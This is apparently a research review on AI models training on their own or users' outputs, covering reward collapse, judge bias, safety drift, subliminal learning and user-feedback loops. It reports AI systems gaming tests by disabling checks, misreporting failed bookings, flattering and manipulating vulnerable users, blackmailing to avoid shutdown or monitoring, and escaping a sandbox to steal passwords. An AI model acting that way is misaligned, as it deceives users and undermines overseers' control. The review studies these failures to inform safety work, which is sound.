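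In a comparison of five rewards that a model can compute from its own outputs, all five helped at first and later failed. Rewarding high probability for the whole answer made answers too short, because each extra token lowers the total probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetition. Majority voting degraded more slowly, but even with the most stable settings it collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

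Runs on 32 or 128 different problems stayed stable for 600 steps, while runs on 512 or more led to reward hacking. With few problems, the model probably settles on an answer to each one and then can't increase its reward further, whereas with thousands, it is easier to earn the reward by learning a single answer for every problem.

### Why wrong votes can still teach

In the small-data experiments, He and colleagues trained a model on majority votes for 32 problems, chosen because the majority answer was almost always wrong. Surprisingly, the model's scores on other problems still improved. The selection formula can't explain this, because it treats each problem separately, whereas a neural network uses the same weights for all of them.

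*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers a convincing explanation of how training can work despite wrong labels. Each training step adds up the weight changes from many problems. At ordinary batch sizes, a problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. If wrong labels push the weights in unrelated directions, their effects mostly cancel, while the effects of right labels add up because they push in a common direction.

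The researchers compared the update from majority votes with the update from true answers on five models. After correcting for sampling noise, the two pointed in the same direction within the margin of error. Randomly flipping 30% of the true labels left the direction unchanged, but flipping about the same share by a rule based on answer length made the update point slightly away from the correct direction. A judge that makes frequent, unrelated errors may therefore do less harm than one whose rare errors all follow the same pattern.

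This fits with the later collapse, because when a model answers 0 to everything, its errors all point the same way. Wilson and colleagues trained for only about 20 steps, and over the nine steps they tracked, the errors were already accumulating slightly faster than they would by chance.

Even in that short run, the model improved more when trained on true answers than on its own majority votes. On a standard set of 500 maths problems, training on votes raised the accuracy of a single answer by 24 percentage points, and training on true answers raised it by 26. The gap was wider for the majority answer among 64 attempts, where accuracy rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with true answers. Training on votes mostly taught the model to give in one attempt the answer that most of its attempts would have given anyway.

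### Why judges favour text like their own

Self-preference may come from familiarity or from a model recognising its own text. A model's own writing has low perplexity for it, meaning the text is predictable to the model, and a judge may mistake predictability for quality. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested both explanations and found that familiarity didn't fully account for the bias. Even among the outputs they found most predictable, judges favoured their own code by a ratio of 1.48, where 1 means no preference. For health answers, the ratio was only 1.03. Self-preference was clearly stronger for outputs that a judge identified as its own.

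Researchers disagree about how strongly models favor their own answers. A judge may choose its own answer because that answer is better, or by chance because it can't identify the right one. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) controlled for the second possibility by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. If the judge still picks the wrong answer, self-preference can't be the reason. Across repeats of four well-known studies, the judges' uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the results lost statistical significance.

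*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) likewise found no significant self-preference in an experiment that removed stylistic clues to authorship and controlled for quality and each judge's strictness. However, authorship labels did bias the judges. Hiding authorship is therefore an easy precaution, although a judge may still recognise the style.

For training, shared mistakes are probably a bigger problem than favouritism. If a model has wrongly learned that a certain function sorts a list in place, it will write code that relies on this and then approve that code in review. A model could accept the errors in its own outputs this way even if it didn't favour its own text over another model's.

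### Other models, several models, and tests

A different model may make different mistakes. In the earlier example, suppose two judges each accept 90% of right outputs and 30% of wrong ones, and their mistakes are independent. Both would accept 81% of the right outputs and 9% of the wrong ones, so keeping only what both accept makes the data 93% right. If they always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 82%, the same as with one judge. Models that learned from similar web text, or from each other's outputs, probably fall somewhere in between.

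A separate judge can be worse than the model's own majority vote. Wilson and colleagues also tested a reward model, trained to score answers. Its updates pointed slightly but measurably further from the correct direction than those from majority voting, because it gave higher scores to certain kinds of response on every problem.

Keeping the judge fixed stops it from drifting along with the model. Shafayat and colleagues trained throughout on majority answers from the original model, which kept training stable with similar accuracy. However, Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the original model were nearly as accurate as fresh votes but moved the model much less in the right direction. Whether the stability outweighs the slower progress probably depends on the length of the run.

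Shafayat and colleagues could find a good point to stop training by holding back 1% of the problems with their answers. They also delayed the collapse, without using any correct answers, by training on the easiest third of the problems, chosen by how strongly the votes agreed. *Co-rewarding* (2025) takes votes across reworded versions of each question and reports stable accuracy where ordinary voting declined sharply. Rewording can expose answers that depend on the phrasing, but not mistakes the model makes however the question is worded.

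Self-judging is most promising when checking a solution is much easier than finding one. In experiments by He and colleagues, small models trained on puzzles where the solver must write a sum that reaches a target number, and each model marked its own solutions. Around step 200, the marking became less accurate as the model learned to exploit it, but accuracy then recovered while the share of correct solutions kept rising. For a model already trained to follow instructions, that share rose from just over 60% to more than 80%. A calculator could have marked the solutions perfectly, so the experiment tests the principle more than it offers a practical method. For real code, a judge that can run tests has a similar advantage, as long as the tests cover what matters.

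### Judging by written principles

Companies can use constitutional training for qualities that no program can test, such as honesty. In this approach, a model grades answers against a set of written principles, called a "constitution". In Anthropic's original 2022 method, the model first criticises its own answers against the principles and rewrites them, and the company fine-tunes it on the rewrites. A model then compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and its choices provide the reward for reinforcement learning.

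The standard here is partly external, because people wrote the principles and can read them, amend them, or keep them the same from round to round. No one can guarantee that a model's unwritten preferences will stay the same. But a model still has to apply the principles, so *r* in the selection formula depends on how the judge interprets them as well as on their wording, and that interpretation can change whenever the judge's weights do.

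A specific principle, such as "Do not reveal a user's home address", constrains the judge more than a vague one, such as "Be helpful without flattering the user", which leaves a lot to interpretation. A model that has become more flattering may mistake a flattering answer for a warm one. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* found that judges favoured their own outputs even when given written criteria. The study tested grading, not training, so it doesn't show that constitutional training fails, but it does suggest that written criteria aren't enough to make a judge neutral.

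A company could measure how the judge's grading changes by having each new version grade the same set of answers, which people have already graded. The company would have to add new answers from time to time, because later versions may make mistakes that don't appear in the original set.

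## Does safe behaviour survive repeated self-training?

Safe behaviour often weakens when a model or agent improves itself, even on harmless tasks. In several experiments, systems that got better at mathematics or programming also became more willing to help with malware and other harmful requests. This is *behavioural drift*, an unintended change in a model's conduct over rounds of training. There is fairly good evidence that it can happen, but much less that it builds up from one generation of models to the next.

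### Why conduct can drift while skill rises

A model mostly learns to refuse harmful requests late in training, from examples of such requests. A loop that then trains the model on programming exercises contains no such examples. The same weights produce both the code and the refusals, so a change that improves the code can weaken the refusals. If that happens, no score falls and nothing in the training corrects it.

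The exercises also teach the model a habit of attempting what the prompt asks, because every rewarded answer is such an attempt and a refusal always scores zero. Some training methods penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point, but they calculate the penalty on its answers to the exercises, so the penalty does little to preserve refusals directly.

If the company tests only skill between rounds, it will build the next version on the weakened one without knowing it.

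### Models that trained themselves

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested four models before and after Absolute Zero training, in which a model writes its own programming problems and solves them. For the harmful requests in HarmBench (400 requests), HEx-PHI (300) and SALAD-Bench (about 21,000), the table shows the percentage of answers that a judge model classed as safe. For RedCode-Gen's 160 requests for malicious code, it shows the percentage that the model refused. MATH-500 measures skill at mathematics.

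| Starting model | MATH-500 | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 64.8 → 74.4 | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – |
| 14B base | 66.2 → 76.2 | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – |
| 7B coder | 54.0 → 72.6 | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| 14B coder | 54.8 → 78.6 | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

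Every safety score fell while the maths scores rose. SALAD-Bench has 21,000 requests, so the drops on it are far too large to be chance. The smallest drop on HarmBench is less certain because it comes to 18 answers out of 400.

It is less clear what the models lost, because at least two of the four had come straight from pretraining, and even the coding models refused only about a third of the malware requests before the loop began. A model that has never learned to refuse can still score as safe if its answer is too muddled to be harmful, so part of the fall in safety scores may only reflect the models getting better at answering.

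Shao and colleagues also repeated the training on the two 7B models for 200 steps and ran HarmBench every 10 steps. Safety scores fell gradually. But all 200 steps belong to one training run, so this doesn't show what happens over several generations of models.

Systems that behaved somewhat safely before self-training are a better test. AgentGen, a planning agent built on the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B, became less safe after training on tasks it had generated. SEAgent learns to operate a desktop computer by practising on its own recent failures. It completed unsafe actions in 39.5% of tests before this training and 55.3% afterwards. Greater competence explains some of the rise, because its success on ordinary tasks in one code editor tripled, and an agent that gets more done can also do more harm. However, the trained agent also carried out some harmful instructions that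 the original had refused outright.

Harmful training data doesn't seem to be the cause. Shao and colleagues examined the problems and solutions from Absolute Zero and found only ordinary coding tasks. They then fine-tuned the 7B coder on its correct solutions, without reinforcement learning, and its HarmBench score fell further, to 52.25%. STaR trains models in a similar way, so a company can't avoid drift just by choosing a simpler loop. The researchers suspect that the pressure to improve at the task is the main cause. The comparison can't isolate the effect of that pressure, since the two methods may have changed the weights by different amounts, but it does show that training on harmless data is enough to lower the score.

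*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a model whose safety training wore off as it repeatedly learned from its own outputs. This happened even though the model refused everything at the start of the runs and a simulated reader wrote only harmless messages that accepted refusals.

*Phantom Gains* (2026) shows how small tests can mislead. With 10 harmful requests, self-trained models appeared to refuse 10 percentage points less often. The researchers then used 50 requests with four tries at each, and ran this test three times on the same saved models. For a model trained on its own majority votes, the refusal rate changed by −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points. Only the −11.5 was statistically significant, and a team that ran the test once could have got that result and published it. The paper concludes only that any change was smaller than about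 11 points. Most of the drops in the table above are also smaller than that, but the collapse in malware refusals is larger.

### Notes, tools and workflows

An agent's behaviour can also change while its weights stay the same. Shao and colleagues had an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through software problems for three rounds and summarise the strategies it had used. Before this, the agent refused 99.4% of RedCode-Gen's 160 harmful requests. With its summaries in the prompt, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The share of ordinary software problems it solved, in a sample of 50, also rose from 46% to 60%.

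The notes put the model in a context where its safety training had less effect. This doesn't mean that the model forgot the training, and deleting the notes should bring the refusals back. A long prompt of human-written coding advice might have the same effect, so comparing the two would show whether it matters that the agent wrote the notes itself. Telling the agent to treat its notes as reference material raised refusals to 66.9%, with no loss of skill on the software problems.

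Notes can also change behaviour abruptly. A simulated customer-service agent stayed safe for about 50 rounds, but after one unjustified refund earned a high rating, it started giving more of them.

In the workflow experiment, a program called AFlow revised the steps in a workflow built on Qwen2.5-72B to improve its score on programming problems. The workflow began with one step, which wrote an answer. After 20 rounds of changes, the best version wrote three answers and chose among them. Accuracy rose from 81.6% to 93.3%, while refusals on RedCode-Gen fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The selection step tended to choose detailed answers. In one case, it chose code that communicated with an attacker's server over code that only printed messages.

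Such a preference can have a large effect. If each answer had an independent 36.3% chance of being a refusal, all three would be refusals only 4.8% of the time, so a selector that always avoided refusals would produce roughly the measured result. This can't be the full explanation, because in practice a model tends to refuse the same requests each time. Nobody had added an unsafe instruction, and a person reading the new workflow would probably have approved it.

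The results on tools are alarming but are weaker evidence of drift. Eight models each made a tool for one task and reused it for a riskier one, and on average they behaved unsafely in 65.5% of 25 cases. When the researchers hid malicious code in popular software projects and asked models to turn those projects into tools, even the most careful model refused only 7.3% of the time. Neither test compared the agent with an earlier, safer version of itself, so the models may have been this unsafe from the start.

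### Did the agent's own changes cause the failures?

In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the effect of self-modification by pairing each agent that could change itself with an identical one that couldn't. Both worked as personal assistants for a fictional user, with access to the user's email, calendar, finances and health records. During each sequence of tasks, the self-modifying agent could rewrite its instructions, memory procedures or tools in response to feedback. The researchers then froze its changes and gave both agents safety tests. Every test could be completed without doing anything unsafe.

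The researchers started with tests that the unchanged agent passed, then rewrote each one up to five times in search of a version that only the self-changing agent would fail. With tests chosen this way, the self-changing agents failed 316 of 720, and the unchanged agents failed none. The zero is a product of that selection, so the result shows that such failures exist, but not how common they are.

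The results for every version of the tests, including those the researchers discarded, are more informative. Self-changing agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%), and unchanged agents failed 833 (24%). In 514 cases only the self-changing agent failed, and in 242 only the unchanged one did. So the agents' changes sometimes prevented a failure, but caused one about twice as often. Even this comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the tests were still being rewritten to catch the self-changing agents. Kimi K2.5 was both the judge and one of the three models in the experiment.

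The study is more convincing about how a useful change becomes dangerous. One agent wrote a tool that hid private details only when asked, which may have been convenient for the original task but was risky everywhere else. Agents that changed their tools failed 55.8% of the final tests, compared with 38.8% for those that changed their instructions and 37.1% for those that changed their memory.

Das and colleagues also built a monitor that reads Kimi's chain of thought. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught only 54.8% of the harmful outputs that involved changed tools, because the reasoning can look harmless when the fault is inside the tool.

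### How a model inherits faults through data

A model trained on an older model's outputs can pick up the older model's faults, even when an external check has filtered those outputs. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), Khalifa, Khan and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini about 16,000 puzzles in which it had to combine a set of numbers to reach a target. The model could also edit the program that tested its answer. The researchers kept the 15,599 solutions that passed. About 1.2% of these (fewer than 200) had passed by cheating, for instance by making the test always report success.

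They then trained eight smaller models by reinforcement learning, using the same test for the reward. Only two learned to cheat from this alone. When the researchers fine-tuned the other six on o4-mini's solutions before the reinforcement learning, several of them also learned to cheat, and Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 96% of problems. It had learned o4-mini's method of disabling the test, whereas a model that discovered cheating by itself changed the target number. Llama 3.1 8B hardly ever cheated even after the fine-tuning, so a small amount of bad data doesn't always have this effect.

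OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a harmless case in which the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The company traced this to a reward for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and that the habit spread to other modes. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, OpenAI explained that later training can spread a rewarded habit, especially if the company reuses the outputs as training data. OpenAI had already started training GPT-5.5 by the time it found the cause. A slight tendency to exaggerate test results could spread in the same way and be much harder to notice than mentions of goblins, which are easy to count.

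### Subliminal learning

Someone who read the data carefully could have found both the cheating and the goblins. In *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a model passes on a trait through data that seems to have nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment:

1. Tell a model (the teacher) that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
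2. Throw out any reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model (the student) on the remaining replies, without mentioning cats.
4. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student's answers sometimes mention cats. In a version with wolves and 10,000 replies, the share of its answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

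Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why a shared starting point matters. In a simplified version, the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small change Δ. For any input, their outputs then differ by about *J*Δ, where *J* is a matrix that records how much each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. To see whether this agrees with the teacher's own change, multiply the two together:

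Δᵀ*J*ᵀ*J*Δ = |*J*Δ|²

Because a square can't be negative, a student that copies the teacher on any inputs, even lists of numbers, never moves against the teacher's change and usually moves partly along with it. A student with different starting weights has a different *J*, so the result could have either sign.

The theorem covers one small training step towards the teacher's full outputs, whereas real students take many steps and usually train only on sampled text. Moving in a similar direction to the teacher also doesn't guarantee that the student will acquire the particular trait.

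Later experiments suggest that the effect is real but fragile. When Nief and colleagues removed the standard opening instructions during testing, the wolf figure fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. They found no effect when they trained all of the model's weights instead of using LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small add-on. However, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find it when they trained all the weights of a small model, so the effect can occur without LoRA.

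Tang and colleagues also tested whether the two models must share a starting point. When the teacher and student were the same small model, 97% of the students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any student in the control group. Among those students, the median gain in the animal's probability was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had read their training data in a different order, only 19% of students exceeded every control, with a median gain of 0.8 points. These results show that a shared start makes the effect much stronger but isn't strictly necessary, whereas *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it is.

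It is still unclear what carries the trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises evidence that much of it lies in a few positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. Matching only how often the teacher used each number preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in some of the models that Tang and colleagues tested, but no more than 36% in others.

Self-training loops often provide the best conditions for subliminal learning, because successive versions may start from the same pretrained model. A new pretraining run would weaken the effect, and having an unrelated model paraphrase the data might too. Most of these experiments tested fondness for an animal, which is very different from dishonesty, although other researchers have transferred hidden triggers for bad behaviour. Reading the training data or filtering it by topic therefore can't guarantee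 that an earlier model's faults stay out.

### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

A model that learns one fault can also develop others. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to reward-hack on coding tasks also became more likely to deceive people and undermine safety work. Jose and Stastny (2026) independently reproduced this with Llama 3.3 70B in *Shallow Beliefs*. They gave the model 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and hints about how to cheat. In most runs, it was cheating almost every time within 24 training steps. It then did worse on unrelated safety tests, such as whether it would use blackmail to stop the installation of a monitoring system. In runs where it never learned to cheat, it did no worse on these tests than before.

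One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case. The model still cheated, but it otherwise behaved about as well as models that hadn't learned to cheat. This suggests that learning to cheat harms other behaviour partly because the model learns that it is the sort of system that breaks rules. Another team found no benefit from the same remedy on other models, so it may not be reliable.

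Jose and Stastny also tried to prepare the model by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. The model then described reward hacking favourably, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models that hadn't been trained on the documents. A company that relies on what a model says about its values could therefore misjudge how the next round of training will change it.

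Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus on 80 of the company's training environments that were known to be open to cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole passwords and attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key. The model from before this training never made unauthorised attacks. Yet the trained model seemed well behaved when there was no obvious grader to satisfy, and the researchers found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or sabotage research. Its misconduct, though severe, was hard to detect with ordinary safety tests because it had a narrow purpose.

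### Does drift compound?

A simple model, purely for illustration, helps to show what compounding would require. Let *d*(*t*) be the amount of drift after *t* rounds, on an invented scale that starts at zero:

*d*(*t*+1) = *a* · *d*(*t*) + *e*

Here *e* is the new drift that each round adds, and *a* is how much of the existing drift carries over. If *e* is 1 and *a* is 0.5, half the old drift disappears each round and the total settles at 2. If *e* stays at 1 and *a* is 1, drift grows by 1 each round and reaches 10 after ten rounds. If *a* is 1.2, drift reaches about 26 after ten rounds and 187 after twenty.

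When *a* is below 1, drift always settles at *e*/(1 − *a*), which may still be too high to accept. When *a* is above 1, drift keeps growing, and reducing *e* only delays it. With *a* at 1.2, for example, halving *e* delays drift reaching 26 by little more than three rounds.

Anthropic's worry that rare misbehaviour could compound depends on *a* staying at or above 1 even after all the company's testing and retraining. Experiments so far haven't settled whether it does. To measure *a*, researchers would need to start several copies of a model with different amounts of drift, put them through the same round and see whether the gaps between them grow.

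In reality, *a* probably differs for each fault. Cheating grew from about 1% of the training data to 96% of one model's answers because it increased the reward. A fault the company tests for and penalises should shrink, while one that doesn't affect selection may be copied more or less unchanged. Average behaviour could therefore improve while an unmeasured fault keeps growing. A model that helps write the safety tests could also affect *a*, because its blind spots might make later faults harder to find.

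The influence could also be good. Anthropic thinks models may be aligned and capable enough to find safety methods that people haven't, or wise enough to stop development if they can't find any. In that case, *a* would fall as the models improved.

### Repairing the damage between rounds

The main argument against compounding is that newer models often behave better than older ones on known problems, even though AI now does more of the work of building them. Companies intervene in the loop and can train against the faults they find. For example, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem that surfaced with Claude 4, whose models sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. AI can also help fix faults, as Chen, Wen and Kirchner's alignment research agents did.

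This is good evidence that companies can keep *a* below 1 for faults they can measure. It is much weaker evidence about other faults, because the model Qi and colleagues trained would also have looked fine on many ordinary tests.

The most direct remedy is to put safety examples back into training. After Absolute Zero lowered the 7B base model's HarmBench score from 64.0% to 59.5%, Shao and colleagues trained the model on 1,000 pairs of safer and less safe answers. Its score rose to 62.75%, regaining 13 of the 18 safe answers it had lost. They call this insufficient, which is true of a single repair. But in the illustration above, removing the same share of drift (72%) after every round would hold the total at about 0.4, even with *a* at 1.2. Any repair that removed more than a sixth of the drift each time would stop the growth.

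That calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the repair works equally well on every fault, including those the safety examples don't cover. The experiment also tested only one small model on one benchmark. Timing probably matters too. Jose and Stastny cite work by Korbak and colleagues, who found that the benefits of adding alignment material before post-training often didn't survive the later stages. A company would probably do better to add safety examples in every round than only at the start. Shao and colleagues note that this requires extra computing power and human supervision, so the loop becomes less autonomous.

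## What goes wrong when a company trains on its users' interactions?

A model that trains on users' reactions gets better at earning good reactions, and people sometimes react well to answers that are bad for them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, and the company suspects that users' ratings contributed. But users' interactions also contain information that a model can't generate itself, and the coding company Cursor reports that its models have improved by learning from it.

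### How the loop works

1. The company releases a version of its model and logs conversations along with users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up, a deleted suggestion or an annoyed follow-up message.
2. It turns the reactions into a reward for reinforcement learning, or picks well-received answers as examples for fine-tuning.
3. Training makes similar answers more likely.
4. The company tests and releases the new version, whose answers affect what users ask next and how they react.

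Because of step 4, the model partly shapes its own next batch of training data. For example, if a version flatters people, users who dislike flattery may leave, and the ratings from those who stay will favour flattery even more.

Approval is a poor measure of benefit even without this effect. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons. People like answers that agree with them. They rate an answer straight away, while the harm may take months to appear. They often can't see what the model did, so a false report that it has booked a flight can get the same thumbs-up as a true one. Some users may also rate dishonestly to push the model towards harmful behaviour. Researchers call a model's excessive flattery and agreement *sycophancy*, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines as the single-minded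 pursuit of human approval.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trains ChatGPT updates with several rewards at once, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). These reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules for model behaviour (the Model Spec), and whether users like it. The April update to GPT-4o added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also changed how the model uses memory and included some fresher data.

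The new model generally did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which cover areas such as maths, coding and personality. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. The company's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. These reflect much the same approval that the training had just rewarded, so the tests were unlikely to show that a model had become too good at getting approval.

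The only warning came from staff who chat with each new model before launch. Some thought this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec discourages it and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. The company gave more weight to the model's good metrics than to a few people's vague unease, and launched it.

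The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a fault that lasted less than a week could affect many people.

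OpenAI then changed its release rules. It promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, consider an extra trial phase for volunteers, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. The first promise is the most important, but outsiders can't easily check it because they don't normally hear about launches blocked by testers' doubts.

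OpenAI also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should reduce answers that people come to regret, but it slows the loop, and someone who depends on a flattering chatbot may stay satisfied for a long time. The company also planned to let users choose among several personalities.

### What caused the flattery?

On April 29, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Three days later, it gave a more cautious "early assessment" that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have made the model more sycophantic. The company believed that these changes had weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had probably amplified the shift.

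An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has a weight *w* and the main reward has the rest, the totals are

honest: 0.8 − 0.3*w*

flattering: 0.6 + 0.3*w*

The honest answer wins as long as *w* is below one third. Suppose *w* starts at 0.2 and the company tests two changes that each add 0.1. Either change alone raises *w* to 0.3, and the honest answer still wins. Together they raise *w* to 0.4 and the flattering answer wins, a problem that testing each change separately would not reveal.

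The case shows that a model can please its trial users, pass a large company's tests and still be bad enough to withdraw. It's unclear how much of the flattery came from the thumbs ratings. To find out, OpenAI would have to train the same update without the new reward and compare the two models, and neither account reports such a comparison. The first account also says OpenAI already used thumbs ratings to teach its models, so April's change added another use of them. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

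### Simulated users who could be swayed

Five months earlier, Williams and colleagues had tested a version of this loop in which user feedback was the main reward. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. In each round, the model talked with the simulated users, the researchers labelled the best-received conversations thumbs-up and the worst-received thumbs-down, and the model trained on those labels. They used a training method called KTO, which suits this data because it learns from single answers marked good or bad, whereas common alternatives need two answers to the same prompt.

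The researchers wrote four kinds of conversation, with 128,000 different openings in total.

| Situation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-style chat wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Support for the idea | Encourage it, sometimes with advice on how |
| A booking tool fails, and the user can't see this | Not mentioning the error | Say the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
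| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | The user going ahead, because the simulation made the experience pleasant | Leave out the risks |
| A question reveals the user's political opinion | Agreement | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. It also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

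Not every user in the therapy conversations would realistically reward bad advice, so the researchers made only some users "gameable", meaning that harmful answers could win their approval. These users had traits such as gullibility or dependence on the chatbot. When only 2% of users were gameable, the model still learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This happened even when the users' descriptions didn't say they were gullible.

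Such a small group is enough because a model can learn to treat its members differently. Suppose that encouraging a bad habit gains one point of reward with a gameable user and loses one point with anyone else. A model that encourages everyone loses 0.96 points per user on average, so training would discourage this. A model that encourages only the gameable 2% gains 0.02 points per user on average. The gain is tiny, but no penalty offsets it. Two per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025 would have been 10 million people, although Williams and colleagues chose the 2% figure themselves and nobody has measured the real share.

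A model usually has no information about the people paid to rate its answers, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. But a user's messages, and any stored memory of earlier chats, reveal a lot about the person giving feedback, so the model could learn tricks that depend on who the user is.

### Remedies that fell short

Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into every round, but this reduced the harmful behaviour very little, even when the examples made up 75% of the training data. Safety examples worked better after Absolute Zero training, probably because its programming exercises merely failed to reward safe conduct, whereas the training in Williams and colleagues' experiments rewarded harm in every round.

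They also had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. They tried giving it a general instruction, a written constitution, or a five-point harm scale, and they also tried using the rejected conversations as bad examples. These filters often reduced the harm, but none was clearly the best. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the trained model from lying about failed bookings, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead. It might ask, for example, whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. Users might never notice this steering, although they would soon find out about a fake booking.

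Standard tests didn't reliably detect any of this. Training on gameable feedback often left the models' scores on public sycophancy and toxicity tests unchanged, and when 2% of users were gameable, the scores showed no difference. The safety examples improved some scores while the harmful advice continued. Reading the models' chain of thought didn't help much either, because it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation.

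The study involved no real users, and Williams and colleagues call the feedback in the third row of the table unrealistic. The study is good evidence that the incentive exists and that even a small model can find and exploit it. It is much weaker evidence about commercial chatbots, where user ratings are one reward among several and the company runs many more tests. Williams and colleagues point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback. That pattern is worth investigating, but it rests on a handful of cases, and companion apps may attract more people who are already vulnerable.

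### Fast loops at Cursor

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI, and its training loops run much faster than ChatGPT's updates. In September 2025, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) described how the company trains Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing a key. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, so Cursor had a large record of which suggestions people accepted and rejected.

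In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and staying silent 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

Tab therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The update formula is valid only for suggestions from the current version of the model, so after each training step Cursor has to release the new version and collect users' reactions to it. One cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours.

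The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the model had the same number of opportunities to make suggestions, users accepted about as many as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Nearly all the benefit came from showing fewer unwanted suggestions, which still helps users concentrate.

Cursor now does something similar with Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company could release a new version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model's weights and tests the new version before releasing it. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages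 fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%.

These gains are believable but modest. As with GPT-4o, though, an A/B test of users' reactions can't fully check a model trained on users' reactions. For example, a programmer may keep an edit with a security flaw for months because nothing has gone wrong yet.

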